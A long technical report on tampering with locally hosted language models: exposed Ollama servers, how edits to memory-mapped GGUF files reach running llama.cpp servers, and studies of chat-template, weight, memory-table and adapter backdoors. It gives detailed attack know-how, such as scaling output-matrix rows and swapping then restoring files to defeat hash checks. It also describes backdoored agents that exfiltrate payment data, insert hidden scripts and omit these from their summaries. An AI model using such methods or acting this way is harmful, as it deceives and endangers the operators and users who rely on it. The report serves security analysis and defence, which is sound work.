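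On macOS and ordinary Linux, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on the loopback address. The sandbox connects to a proxy, which requires a secret token before it passes requests on to Ollama. But when Ollama runs directly on Windows, NemoClaw still sets it to listen on 0.0.0.0 without a login so that Docker containers can reach it. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that version 0.0.106, released on 10 August, won't start the proxy unless Ollama is on loopback. That check probably doesn't cover the Windows setup, which The Hacker News still described as open two weeks later.

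The public record of the flaw, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. It mentions only Linux and lists the impact on integrity as "none", although Itach and Luz rewrote a model's template. It also describes an attack from a neighbouring network that needs no action by the victim, which fits a direct connection from another device better than a visit to a web page. With the integrity impact rated high and everything else unchanged, the standard formula would give a score of 8.8. A company that uses such records to decide what to fix could conclude that its models were safe from alteration.

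Like NemoClaw, Ollama's own Docker image makes Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0. It does so inside the container, because Docker could not otherwise forward requests to Ollama. The `Host` check should therefore be off there too. Publishing the port only on the host's loopback address keeps other machines out, but a browser on that host could still deliver requests from a malicious page. This is an inference from how Ollama works, since Itach and Luz demonstrated the attack only on NemoClaw.

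### Signs of outside access on open servers

Some operators expose Ollama to the whole internet deliberately, and others do so by accident, which is easy with Docker. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the port option in Ollama's Docker example accepts connections from other machines by default, and that Docker routes this traffic around `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool. An operator who has blocked the port in `ufw` may wrongly believe it is closed.

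The article also describes a scan that the security company Rapid7 ran on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 requested the lists of installed models from open Ollama servers and looked for names that the owners were unlikely to have chosen. It found such names on 4,209 of 7,675 servers (54.8 percent).

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Markers such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, some with the server's own address in the name | 3,091 |
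| Models loaded from a bare numerical address and port | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnel services or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| Models called `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` or `claude-3-opus` | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths, for example to a password file | 55 |

The rows add up to 7,874, so many servers had traces of more than one kind. Markers help an attacker find servers to exploit. If a server downloads a model from the attacker's address, the attacker learns that the server carries out requests and can connect to the outside. Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that the servers' owners rarely look at the list.

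Commercial model names are weaker evidence because some programs request a model by a name such as `gpt-4o`, and Ollama's documentation suggests copying a local model to such a name to make them work. Owners may therefore have created some of those 1,190 entries themselves. This does not change the overall finding much, since the 3,091 servers with markers alone make up about 40 percent of the total.

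A suspicious name can show that somebody added an entry to the list, but not what else that person did. For example, the file paths on 55 servers resemble attempts to use Probllama. They point to password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. Rapid7 could not determine whether any attempt succeeded. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, the investigators only read information and did not establish whether the servers ran vulnerable versions.

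A list without strange names is also weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the server. An intruder can delete an entry after using it. An attacker who copied the NemoClaw method would overwrite an existing model and keep its name, so Rapid7's search would not find the change. The model's hash in Ollama's list would change, but only someone who had recorded the old hash could tell. Rapid7's figure therefore measures how often outsiders left visible traces, and the number of servers with altered models could be much higher or lower.

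Many intruders probably want computing power more than control over what the models answer. In January 2026 The Hacker News described a criminal operation that searched for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their responses and sold access to them at a discount. Such a seller has good reason not to tamper with the models, since buyers want them to work. Ollama can also pass requests to paid models in its cloud, and 79 percent of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one of these models. Outsiders could use them at the owner's expense if the server was signed in to an Ollama account, though Rapid7 did not test this.

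### Why the counts of open servers differ

Rapid7's count of 7,675 servers is much lower than the 175,000 in *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet. This is probably mainly because Rapid7 counted the servers it found on one day, whereas SentinelLABS counted every distinct host that appeared at least once in 293 days of scanning.

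Most of those hosts were not open continuously. About 36 percent, or some 63,000, appeared in only one observation. Many were on home and office connections, where internet providers sometimes change customers' addresses. If the study identified hosts by address, it would have counted a computer again each time its address changed.

The study also describes a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts that produced most of the observations. This is a fairer comparison with a one-day scan, but it is still three times Rapid7's figure. LeakIX reported a number in between, about 12,000, in February 2026. The remaining gap could come from differences in the ports and networks scanned, or from owners who had closed their servers by November. Counting decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers may also widen the gap, and Rapid7 argues that counts of this kind should leave out servers that are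 probably decoys.

All three counts include only servers that answer requests from the internet. They would exclude an Ollama server behind an office router, even though a notebook in a neighboring container could still overwrite its models.

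## When a change on disk reaches a running model

After a program changes a model file, a running model may change with the next token, stay the same until the server reloads the file, or stop because the server crashes. The outcome depends on how the program made the change and whether the server still reads its weights from the file or has its own copy.

### From the file to the next token

Linux keeps recently used file contents in the page cache, an area of memory divided into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes each. When a program reads a file in the ordinary way, the kernel loads the needed pages into the page cache and copies their contents into the program's own memory. Later changes to the file do not affect that copy.

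Memory mapping skips the copying. When the inference server maps the GGUF file, the kernel at first only records which memory addresses correspond to which parts of the file. As *Why memory-mapped files exist* explains, the processor raises a page fault when the program first accesses an address whose page is not in memory. The kernel then loads the page from disk into the page cache, and the program reads it there. Other programs that map the file get the same page.

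llama.cpp has loaded weights this way since spring 2023. One of the volunteers who made the change, justine (2023), reported that models loaded 100 times faster and used half as much memory. The loader gives each tensor an address inside the mapped file, and the calculation reads the weights from that address. The original llama.cpp commit message describes the file cache pages as directly accessible to the inference processes. This works well as long as nobody changes the file while a server is using it.

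If a program in another container overwrites a few bytes in the middle of the same file, the kernel changes the page in the page cache and writes it to disk later. The inference server has that page mapped, so its next calculation with those weights uses the new values, possibly before they are on the disk. The server receives no notification. The container boundary makes no difference, because the containers share one kernel and therefore one page cache.

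Most language models use nearly all their weights for every token, so an edit usually affects the next token. If the edit happens while the server is computing a token, that token may come from a mixture of old and new weights. The server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, and these still come from the old weights. An edit to an early layer may therefore have its full effect only in a new conversation. An edit to the model's last matrix takes full effect at once, because the server uses that matrix afresh for each token.

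### Why mapping does not protect the file

A server that maps a file does not stop other programs from writing to it. Linux once had an option, MAP_DENYWRITE, that made such writes fail. According to the Linux manual page *mmap(2)*, the kernel now ignores the option because it allowed denial-of-service attacks.

llama.cpp uses a shared mapping, and switching to a private one would not dependably stop changes on disk from reaching a running model. With a private mapping, the kernel makes a private copy of a page only when the program itself writes to that page. An inference server never writes to its weights, so it would keep reading the shared page. The manual does not specify whether later changes to a file are visible in a private mapping, but on Linux they are in practice, according to izbyshev (2021) in *Suppressing SIGBUS signals*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN.

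### Editing, replacing and truncating

Editing in place changes the contents of the existing file, and it is the only one of these methods that can quietly alter a running model.

When a new model file replaces the old one by rename, the directory points to the new file, but the server's mapping still points to the old one. GNU's *Memory-mapped I/O* explains that a mapping holds its own reference to the file, even after the program closes the file. The old model therefore stays on disk without a name, and the server keeps using it until it loads the model again.

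During that time, the file on disk differs from the running model. An administrator who hashes the file checks the new version while employees are still using the old one. An attacker can also replace the file, wait for a restart and then put the original back. The hash would then be correct even though the server was running the altered model. One clue on Linux is that the list of a process's mappings marks a file that no longer has a name as deleted.

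On the example server, an intruder in the notebook can replace the model file but not edit it, so the employees would get the altered model only after the next restart. An intruder in the chat interface, which runs as root, can edit the file in place and may be able to change answers immediately.

Truncating a file means cutting it short. If the server then reads a weight past the new end, the kernel sends it a SIGBUS signal, which normally terminates the program. An earlier version of the manual text, quoted by Kerrisk in *mmap.2*, mentions truncation by another process as a cause. Since the model uses nearly all its weights for each token, the server would probably crash on the next request.

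Administrators can cause this by accident when they copy a new model over a loaded one. The usual copy command on Linux truncates the existing file and then writes the new contents into it in place. The server may crash, or it may keep running if nobody sends a request until the copy is complete. It would then read the new file's bytes at the old file's tensor positions, which produces nonsense unless both files have the same layout. Copying the new model under a temporary name and then renaming it avoids the problem.

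A crash can also help an attacker who has no permission to restart the server. Operators often configure Docker to restart a container that stops unexpectedly, and the restarted server loads whatever file then has the model's name.

### Bednarski's demonstration

In March 2026 the developer Piotr Bednarski reported that he had changed the answers of a running llama-server by editing its model file, without restarting the server or injecting code into it. In a Hacker News post under the name piotrbednarsalt, he described a proof of concept that made the model answer "Pwned" to every prompt. He used a quantized GGUF file of TinyLlama, a model with about 1.1 billion weights.

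He edited the output matrix, the last set of weights in the calculation, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. The server multiplies this list by each row to get one score per token, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Multiplying every weight in a row by the same factor multiplies that token's logit by that factor too.

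Quantized formats make this edit easy because they store a common scale for each small block of weights. Bednarski changed the scales and left the individual weights alone. His target word was harder to produce because it is three tokens in TinyLlama's vocabulary. When he strengthened all three equally, the model kept repeating the first. He had to find a separate factor for each token, partly because the third was already likely after the first two.

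The report comes from one author and concerns one small model. Two days after he posted it, nobody else had commented. But the basic result is credible because the mechanism fits how Linux and llama.cpp handle mapped files.

Bednarski calls this kind of attack "zero-permission", which is misleading because the attacker needs write permission on the model file. The attacker does not need permission to debug the server or write to its memory. Linux restricts that access much more tightly than most people restrict a models directory, so the file is easier to attack.

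### The arithmetic of a larger row

The server turns logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If token *i* has the logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. An invented vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 3 and 1 shows what happens when an attacker multiplies the third row by 6.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
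|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 70.5% | 4 | 11.4% |
| B | 3 | 26.0% | 3 | 4.2% |
| C | 1 | 3.5% | 6 | 84.4% |

The logit of token C rises by 5. Because softmax is exponential, C's probability relative to each of the other tokens grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The rows for A and B have not changed, and their probabilities fall only because all probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

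llama-server's usual settings make the change even sharper. By default, the server keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95 percent and then gives the leading one a further advantage. With the defaults in Debian's manual page of August 2026, it would never choose C before the edit, because A and B already reach 96.5 percent. After the edit it would choose C about 92 percent of the time.

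The method fails when the token's logit is negative. If C's logit started at −1, multiplying its row by 6 would lower the logit to −6 and C's probability from about 0.5 percent to about 0.003 percent. A larger factor would lower both further. The sign of a token's logit depends on the preceding text, so an enlarged row can force a word after some prompts and suppress it after others. Bednarski's claim that the output appeared regardless of the prompt may therefore be true of the prompts he tried but not of every prompt.

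### Weights in GPU memory

If the machine has a separate graphics card, the server copies weights into the card's own memory at start-up, and later edits to the file do not reach that copy. *Model Loading* (2026), an AI-generated walkthrough of llama.cpp's source code, quotes the part of the loader that decides whether to copy a tensor. The loader copies the tensor if it has a place in GPU memory, and gives it an address in the mapped file if it has no memory of its own.

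By default, llama.cpp calculates how many layers fit on the GPU. If the whole model does not fit, it leaves the early layers on the CPU and puts the end of the model on the GPU. In the walkthrough's example, the model has 32 layers and the number of GPU layers is set to 24. The output matrix counts as one of the 24, so the GPU gets that matrix and the last 23 layers, while the first nine stay in main memory.

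By the same formula, setting the number of GPU layers to one moves only the output matrix to the GPU. Bednarski's edit would therefore fail on an ordinary PC that offloads even one layer to its graphics card, and his own test presumably ran on the CPU. An attacker could still edit the early layers of a model split between the CPU and GPU while it was running.

The input embedding, a table that converts each token into the numbers the network works on, stays in main memory even when every layer is on the GPU. According to a comment in the loader code, moving it to the GPU would bring very little benefit. The table is a small part of most models, but danielhanchen, in *llama*, describes a model with an additional embedding table of 26.8 GiB. llama.cpp keeps this additional table in main memory and reads 16 short pieces of it for each token. An operator may believe the whole model is on the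 GPU while the server still reads part of it from the file.

Edits to a model file may not reach the running model even if the server has the file mapped. Lin (2026), in *fix*, a proposed patch for llama.cpp's Python bindings, notes that the entire file stays mapped after the program has copied all the weights to the GPU. An administrator who finds the file in the server's list of mappings therefore cannot tell which tensors the server still reads from it. If the file is not in the list, the server has its own copy of everything, and edits cannot reach the running model.

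### Weights rearranged for the CPU

llama.cpp can also copy weights when it runs entirely on the CPU. At start-up it rearranges some quantized tensors into an order that the processor can handle faster, which is called repacking. The rearranged weights are in new memory, and the server no longer needs the originals in the mapped file.

Repacking can make a model considerably faster. localLLM, a package that runs llama.cpp from the programming language R, enabled repacking in its Mac version in 2026. On an Apple M3 Pro using only the CPU, one model went from 39 to 51 tokens per second.

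llama.cpp repacks only certain number formats, and which ones depends on the processor. A single GGUF file often contains several formats. In Bednarski's file, the output matrix was in a format called Q6_K, which uses about six bits per weight, while most of the other tensors would have used about four. The server may have repacked many of the others and left the output matrix in the mapping. He does not mention repacking, so this is only a possible explanation for why his edit worked.

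On a CPU-only server with default settings, edits to some tensors may therefore take effect at the next token, and edits to others only after a restart. An edit that affects both kinds could leave the running model matching neither the old file nor the new one.

### llama.cpp's load modes

The operator can also choose how llama.cpp reads the file. In the August 2026 manual, a single load-mode option replaces several older ones.

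| Load mode | How the server holds weights that stay with the CPU | Can an edit in place reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| `mmap` (default) | Reads them from the mapped file | Yes, unless repacked |
| `mmap+mlock` | Same, and keeps the pages in memory | Yes, unless repacked |
| `none` | Copies them at start-up | No |
| `mlock` | Copies them and keeps the copy in memory | No |
| `dio` | Copies them, bypassing the page cache | No |

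The `mmap+mlock` mode locks the model in memory, but this only prevents the kernel from removing the pages when memory runs short. Another program can still change what the pages contain.

The last mode, `dio` (direct I/O), was briefly the default. *Async DirectIO model loading on Linux* (JTischbein, 2025) proposed it in December 2025 as a faster way to load large models. On a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer for AI work, a model with 120 billion weights took about 110 seconds to load through a mapping the first time and 67 seconds after that. With direct I/O, it took about 10.5 seconds every time. Results on other machines were mixed. On one Mac, turning mapping off increased the total time of a short test from under 5 seconds to 18.

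In January 2026 llama.cpp added a separate direct I/O option. A copy of its server documentation from that period lists the option as enabled by default and as taking precedence over mapping. On 27 January reviewers approved ggerganov's (2026) proposal, *llama : disable Direct IO by default*, and the project returned to mapping. Debian's manual from the following spring lists mapping as enabled and direct I/O as disabled.

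For part of January, a llama-server on Linux with default settings normally made its own copy of the weights, as long as the file system supported direct I/O. The developers had made the change for speed, but it also kept edits to the file from reaching a running model. Bednarski published his demonstration in early March, after memory mapping had become the default again. An operator who installed each new version would have been exposed, protected and exposed again within a few weeks.

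The August manual also lists automatic GPU layers and repacking as defaults. The October 2026 version that localLLM includes has an automatic load mode, which maps the model if the device supports mapping and otherwise reads it normally, so mapping is still the usual case. An operator who wants a particular behaviour has to set the load mode explicitly. Copying the weights generally takes more memory than mapping them.

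Whether llama.cpp maps the model file can also depend on the program that starts it. The code in Lin's patch shows that the Python bindings turn mapping off whenever the user loads a LoRA adapter, so two people with the same model and the same version of llama.cpp could get different results from the same edit.

### Apple computers

Recent Macs have unified memory, so the CPU and GPU share the same physical memory, and llama.cpp gives the GPU direct access to the mapped file. An in-place edit should therefore reach the running model even when the GPU does all the computation. This includes edits to the output matrix, which a separate graphics card would have copied. This conclusion is based on how the loader works, since Bednarski's post does not describe a test on a Mac.

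Many PC processors also contain a GPU that uses main memory, but sharing memory is not enough, because the software has to support direct access. In *llama : add --hugepages for HugeTLB-backed weight loading (Linux)*, doctorjei (2026) noted in April that llama.cpp had this feature switched off in its code for NVIDIA and AMD graphics. doctorjei proposed enabling it for AMD's integrated GPUs, but the maintainers closed the proposal without adopting it.

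The brief switch to direct I/O probably made no difference on Macs. The maintainers planned for llama.cpp to detect that direct I/O was unavailable there and fall back to mapping.

### Ollama and vLLM

Ollama has its own method for loading models, which has varied with the version, the hardware and the engine that runs the model. Some configurations copy the weights even when only the CPU uses them, so Bednarski's result for llama-server may not apply to Ollama, even where Ollama uses llama.cpp's code.

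By default, Ollama removes a model from memory after a few minutes without requests and loads it again when the next request arrives. If an attacker replaces the model file during an idle period, such as a lunch break, the next person to send a request may get the altered model without anyone restarting the server. A llama-server with one fixed model might run for months before it reads the file again.

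Changes through Ollama's management interface do not have to wait for a restart either, as the attack on NemoClaw showed.

vLLM normally copies all the weights into its own memory, usually on the GPU, when it starts. Editing the model directory later changes nothing until the next start. Adapters can be an exception. If the operator has allowed vLLM to load adapters while it is running, it reads the adapter's files when somebody asks for them, so a change to an adapter can take effect while the base model stays the same.

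Servers that copy the model file into memory are also exposed while copying it. Loading a large model can take a minute or more, and a program that edits the file during that time can change any data the server has not read yet.

### Docker Desktop and network shares

A live edit requires the writer and the inference server to share a page cache, so both must run on the same machine. Containers on one Linux host share a page cache.

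On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop's virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache. Models in a named volume are on the virtual machine's disk, so containers can affect each other as they would on an ordinary Linux host. If the models are in a bind-mounted directory on the Mac or PC, a program outside the virtual machine changes the host's copy of the page, and the container may keep reading an older copy until the file-sharing layer passes the change on. The delay may depend on which sharing method Docker Desktop uses.

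Network shares have the same delay. If a notebook on one machine edits a model on an NFS share, an inference server on another machine may still have the old pages in its cache. Its running model might change later, change only in part, or stay the same until a restart. This would make the attack harder to control, but it would also make it harder for an administrator to work out which version employees had been using.

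If an operator bind-mounts only `model.gguf` and not its directory, the container stays attached to that particular file. If someone on the host then replaces the file by rename, restarting the server program inside the container still loads the old one. The new file appears only after Docker restarts the container and sets up the mount again.

### No check on what the server has loaded

llama-server does not check whether anyone has altered the weights. It has an option to examine tensor data, `--check-tensors`, but this is off by default and looks only for invalid values, such as the result of a division by zero. An attacker who enlarges a row of the output matrix writes ordinary numbers, which would pass.

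*Tokenzier backdoor*, an anonymous post on Hugging Face, describes changing one entry in a GGUF file's vocabulary and loading the modified file in llama.cpp without any warning. This is a single unverified account, but the result is what one would expect from a format with no checksum.

Checking the file's hash at start-up also would not reveal an edit made while the server is running. The server would have to keep repeating the check, which means reading several gigabytes each time, or use a copy that other programs cannot change.

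The tokenizer, chat template and configuration are less exposed to live edits than the weights, because llama-server reads them into its own memory while it loads the model. If an attacker edits the template inside a GGUF file that llama-server is using, the change takes effect only after a reload, whereas edited weights in the same file might take effect at once. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, says that when a model is stored as separate files, the software likewise loads the tokenizer file when it initialises the model.

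The table shows when each kind of change takes effect on a Linux host. When llama-server splits a model between the CPU and a separate graphics card, the middle column applies to the tensors it still reads from the file and the right-hand column to the rest.

| Change | Weights read from the mapped file | Weights copied at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Editing weights in place | At once, usually from the next token | At the next reload |
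| Editing the tokenizer, chat template or configuration inside a GGUF file | At the next reload | At the next reload |
| Replacing the file by rename | At the next reload | At the next reload |
| Truncating the file | At once: the server probably crashes at the next request | At the next reload, which fails |
| Copying another model over the file | At once: a crash, or answers from mismatched weights | At the next reload |

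## What an attacker gains by changing a model file

An attacker who changes the chat template can add hidden instructions to the text the model receives. Changing the weights or adapters alters the model itself. Some files also let an attacker run programs on the machine, which can do more harm than anything the model writes.

Most research on altered models deals with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers report the attack success rate, or how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present, and also check how the model behaves without the trigger. People would soon replace a model that constantly gave wrong answers, so a backdoor is useful to an attacker mainly because it stays inactive most of the time.

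### Chat templates

Changing a template requires no training, no GPU and little knowledge of machine learning. In their template study, Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to each template. These lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts a hidden instruction at the top of the model's input, ahead of any system prompt from the operator. Otherwise, the template's output is identical to the original's.

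The model follows the hidden instruction, as it follows the operator's, because its training gave priority to text in that position. The user never sees the hidden instruction.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase, on 500 inputs per combination. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a careful user might well write.

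| Model family | Correct answers, original template | Correct answers, altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of all models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model correctly answered the priesthood with the original template. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered just as confidently that his father had planned for him to become a doctor.

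Accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points when only the phrase or only the altered template was present. The largest change was 6 points, for GPT-OSS. The altered template produces identical text when the phrase is absent, so this difference probably comes from the wording of the phrase or from chance.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. The address appeared in about 90 percent of triggered answers when it was in plain view, 81 percent when it was in an invisible comment, and 67 percent when it was encoded. No model produced the address unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present. Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because all four run the template first.

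#### Templates and agents

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls an agent. The researchers gave an altered Qwen3 model to browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The wording of the payment form triggered the instruction, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached a payment form.

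The other case used OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also inserted a script from the attacker's address. Its summary of the changes did not mention the script. The script ran in the browser of anyone who later opened the application, so the harm spread to people who had never used the model. In five trials without the phrase, the agent did not insert the script.

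These case studies are small, but the researchers also ran 3,868 trials on two standard collections of agent tasks. On AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office work, the attack succeeded in 69 percent of triggered trials with GPT-OSS-20B, 61 percent with Mistral-8B and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. Qwen3-8B writes out long reasoning before it acts, and in most of the failed attacks it either focused on the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning. The researchers therefore do not regard its lower attack success rate as a safety feature.

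On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83 percent of trials with Mistral-8B and 33.5 percent with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B already chose the attacker's tool in 17.2 percent of trials with the original template, so the backdoor roughly doubled that rate.

Both collections come with defences against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. Most of these defences made almost no difference, because the template places its instruction where the operator's instructions belong. One defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

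#### What this means for a local attacker

The same templates would work if an intruder wrote them to a models directory. A local intruder may be able to choose a better trigger than a distant publisher could, because somebody who controls the chat interface on the example server can read what the employees write and pick a phrase they often use. The attacker can also omit the trigger, as in the NemoClaw attack, where the altered template added the same text to every system message.

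A longer template shifts everything after it in a GGUF file, so the attacker has to rewrite the whole file and then wait for a reload. The template also applies only to chat requests, so it has no effect when a program sends llama-server plain text to complete.

Choosing a better model would probably not help. Attacks succeeded more often against models that follow instructions more faithfully, although the study did not establish that one causes the other.

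### Tokenizers and configuration

The tokenizer gives an attacker narrower control. The server uses the tokenizer's vocabulary to turn the tokens the model generates into text. If an attacker changes the text for one token, the server prints the new text every time the model generates that token. The change has no trigger, so users are likely to notice it if the token is common. The anonymous Hugging Face post describes a changed vocabulary entry but contains no measurements.

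If an attacker changes the configuration, for example the number of layers, the model will probably either fail to load or output nonsense. This can take the model out of service, but deleting the file can do that too.

### Weights

An attacker can ruin a model by overwriting some of its weights at random. Forcing one word into its answers takes a little more care, as Bednarski's demonstration showed. A backdoor is much harder to build, because the attacker has to find changes that produce a chosen output after a trigger and leave other answers unchanged.

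*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tests backdoors in the weights of 18 models with between 124 million and 31.3 billion parameters. It assumes an attacker who can read and write the whole weight file but cannot observe the running model. Its examples are a dishonest maintainer, someone who hijacks a publishing account, and someone who intercepts a download. An intruder with a writable mount has the same access.

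The method uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the target text. At each step, the program selects a row of weights with a large effect, changes it slightly and recalculates the gradients. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. Tanveer tried random changes on three models, and none produced the target within 500 steps, so the attacker does need the gradients. Calculating them takes a capable GPU, but the attacker can do this elsewhere on a public copy of the model and bring only the result to the victim's machine.

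In the main experiments, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact target, usually a short marker word. Tanveer ran each of these experiments once and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in one answer, and some experiments were incomplete, so the results do not establish a 44 percent success rate. Three more models produced the target when Tanveer allowed larger changes or tried other triggers, so a failure in the main experiments does not show that a model is resistant.

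#### Side effects on ordinary answers

Tanveer measured the side effects by comparing the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models on eight fixed prompts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the original model's probability for token *i* and *q*ᵢ is the altered model's. The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The table shows the average for the three models in these tests that produced the target.

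| Altered model | Average divergence | Positions where the likeliest next token stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.678 | 80% |

The result for Phi-2 is the most worrying. The attack took five and a half minutes and changed roughly 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002 percent. On the eight prompts, the altered model was almost indistinguishable from the original. The attack did far more damage to Phi-4-mini. Its perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the words that actually come next, went from 33 to 10,894. Users would probably notice damage on that scale within a few messages.

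A marker word is harmless, so Tanveer also tried a longer target, a request to run a tool, on ten models. GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced it exactly. Phi-2 did not, even after 10,000 steps. Tanveer did not measure side effects for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, so no model in the study was shown to produce the harmful request while keeping its ordinary answers intact. The models also only wrote the request, and whether the tool runs depends on the program that receives it.

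#### Quantization and detection

Quantization may make this attack harder, because rounding can erase a change that is smaller than the rounding step. When Tanveer rounded the altered weights of the three models in the table to eight or four bits, none still produced the exact target. But the test used a simplified form of rounding, and an attacker could design the changes to account for rounding. The GGUF files in the study held 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so the study does not establish how well the method works on the four-bit files that many people run at home.

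Someone who has the original weights can find the edit fairly easily, because the few changed rows differ from the original far more than the other rows do. But ordinary fine-tuning also leaves large differences, so a difference alone does not prove malice. Tanveer's scanner can also work without the original. It identified four of five backdoored models, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so an administrator would still have many models to check.

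### BadEngram and models with a built-in memory

Some new models contain a large table of learned values that they look up by short sequences of tokens. The table adds knowledge to a model without much extra computation per token. A set of weights called a gate controls how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the calculation. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in this memory system without changing the rest of the model.

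The researchers first built a small model with 14.2 million weights, in which they could examine each step. The backdoor worked on 96.6 percent of inputs with the trigger and 0.1 percent of matching inputs without it, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6 percent. When they replaced the retrieved values with the original ones, or closed the gates around the trigger, the success rate fell below 0.4 percent even though the trigger was still in the input, so the backdoor depended on the memory.

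In the small model, a larger edit was also worse for the attacker. The successful version changed 72 rows of the tables and the weights that process the retrieved values. When the researchers let the attack change about 39,000 rows, its success rate stayed about the same, but ordinary accuracy fell to 89.3 percent.

They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. This time they left the memory table alone and changed only six tensors that process what the model retrieves. These tensors hold 32.8 million weights, or 0.019 percent of the model. The trigger was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The researchers trained separate versions for two sets of test requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

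| Condition | Harmful answers, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

These figures leave out answers that agreed to a request but contained nothing useful. Including them would make the AdvBench figure 84 percent. A second trigger phrase, tested on HarmBench, reached 67 percent. On 100 ordinary factual questions without the trigger, the modified model scored 84 percent and the original scored 87 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

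The researchers installed the backdoor by writing the six tensors into an existing GGUF file. A comparison of the original and modified files confirmed that only these tensors differed and that the metadata were identical. An intruder with write access to a shared models directory could therefore make the same change without rebuilding the file, and inspecting the metadata would not reveal it.

Training took a few hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU that people can rent, so the cost is modest. The expertise required is a greater barrier, and the method works only on models with this kind of memory.

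It is also unclear why an attacker would want this backdoor on someone else's machine. Anyone who wants harmful answers from a public model can alter their own copy. The backdoor would be more useful against a public chat service, where an outsider who knew the trigger could get answers the operator meant to block. The same training might produce other behaviours, such as false answers on a chosen subject, but Fogel and colleagues did not test this on the large model.

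### Adapters

Adapters are small enough for an attacker to train one on a home computer. In September 2026 the software company Red Hat reproduced originsec's published demonstration, *The Mole in the Model*. The demonstration featured an invented pharmaceutical company whose assistant could send emails and save notes. The base model was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, and the adapter was a 35-megabyte file.

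The training data consisted of 270 short examples. In 130 of them, the assistant received confidential data about a drug, emailed the data to an outside address and then replied as if nothing had happened. The other 140 showed normal behaviour, including legitimate emails to colleagues. The normal examples mattered because an assistant that misused email every time, or stopped using it, would attract attention. Training took six and a half minutes on a gaming graphics card.

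The trigger was the subject matter, so there is no fixed phrase to search for. Red Hat tested four prompts, two of which contained confidential information. The base model behaved properly on all four. With the adapter, the model tried to send out the confidential data from both prompts that contained it, and behaved properly on the other two. The plan to steal the data appeared in a reasoning section that the chat interface did not show to the user.

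Red Hat simulated the theft with fictitious drug data and addresses and a stand-in email tool that only added a line to a local file. The demonstration therefore shows that a model can learn to request such a transfer selectively, but four prompts are too few to estimate how often it would do so. Red Hat did not measure how the adapter affected ordinary work, though one of the printed answers suggests some damage. When asked to help write a section on a compound's stability, the base model offered a draft, but the model with the adapter returned a vague three-point summary. The theft might be harder to notice with a larger model.

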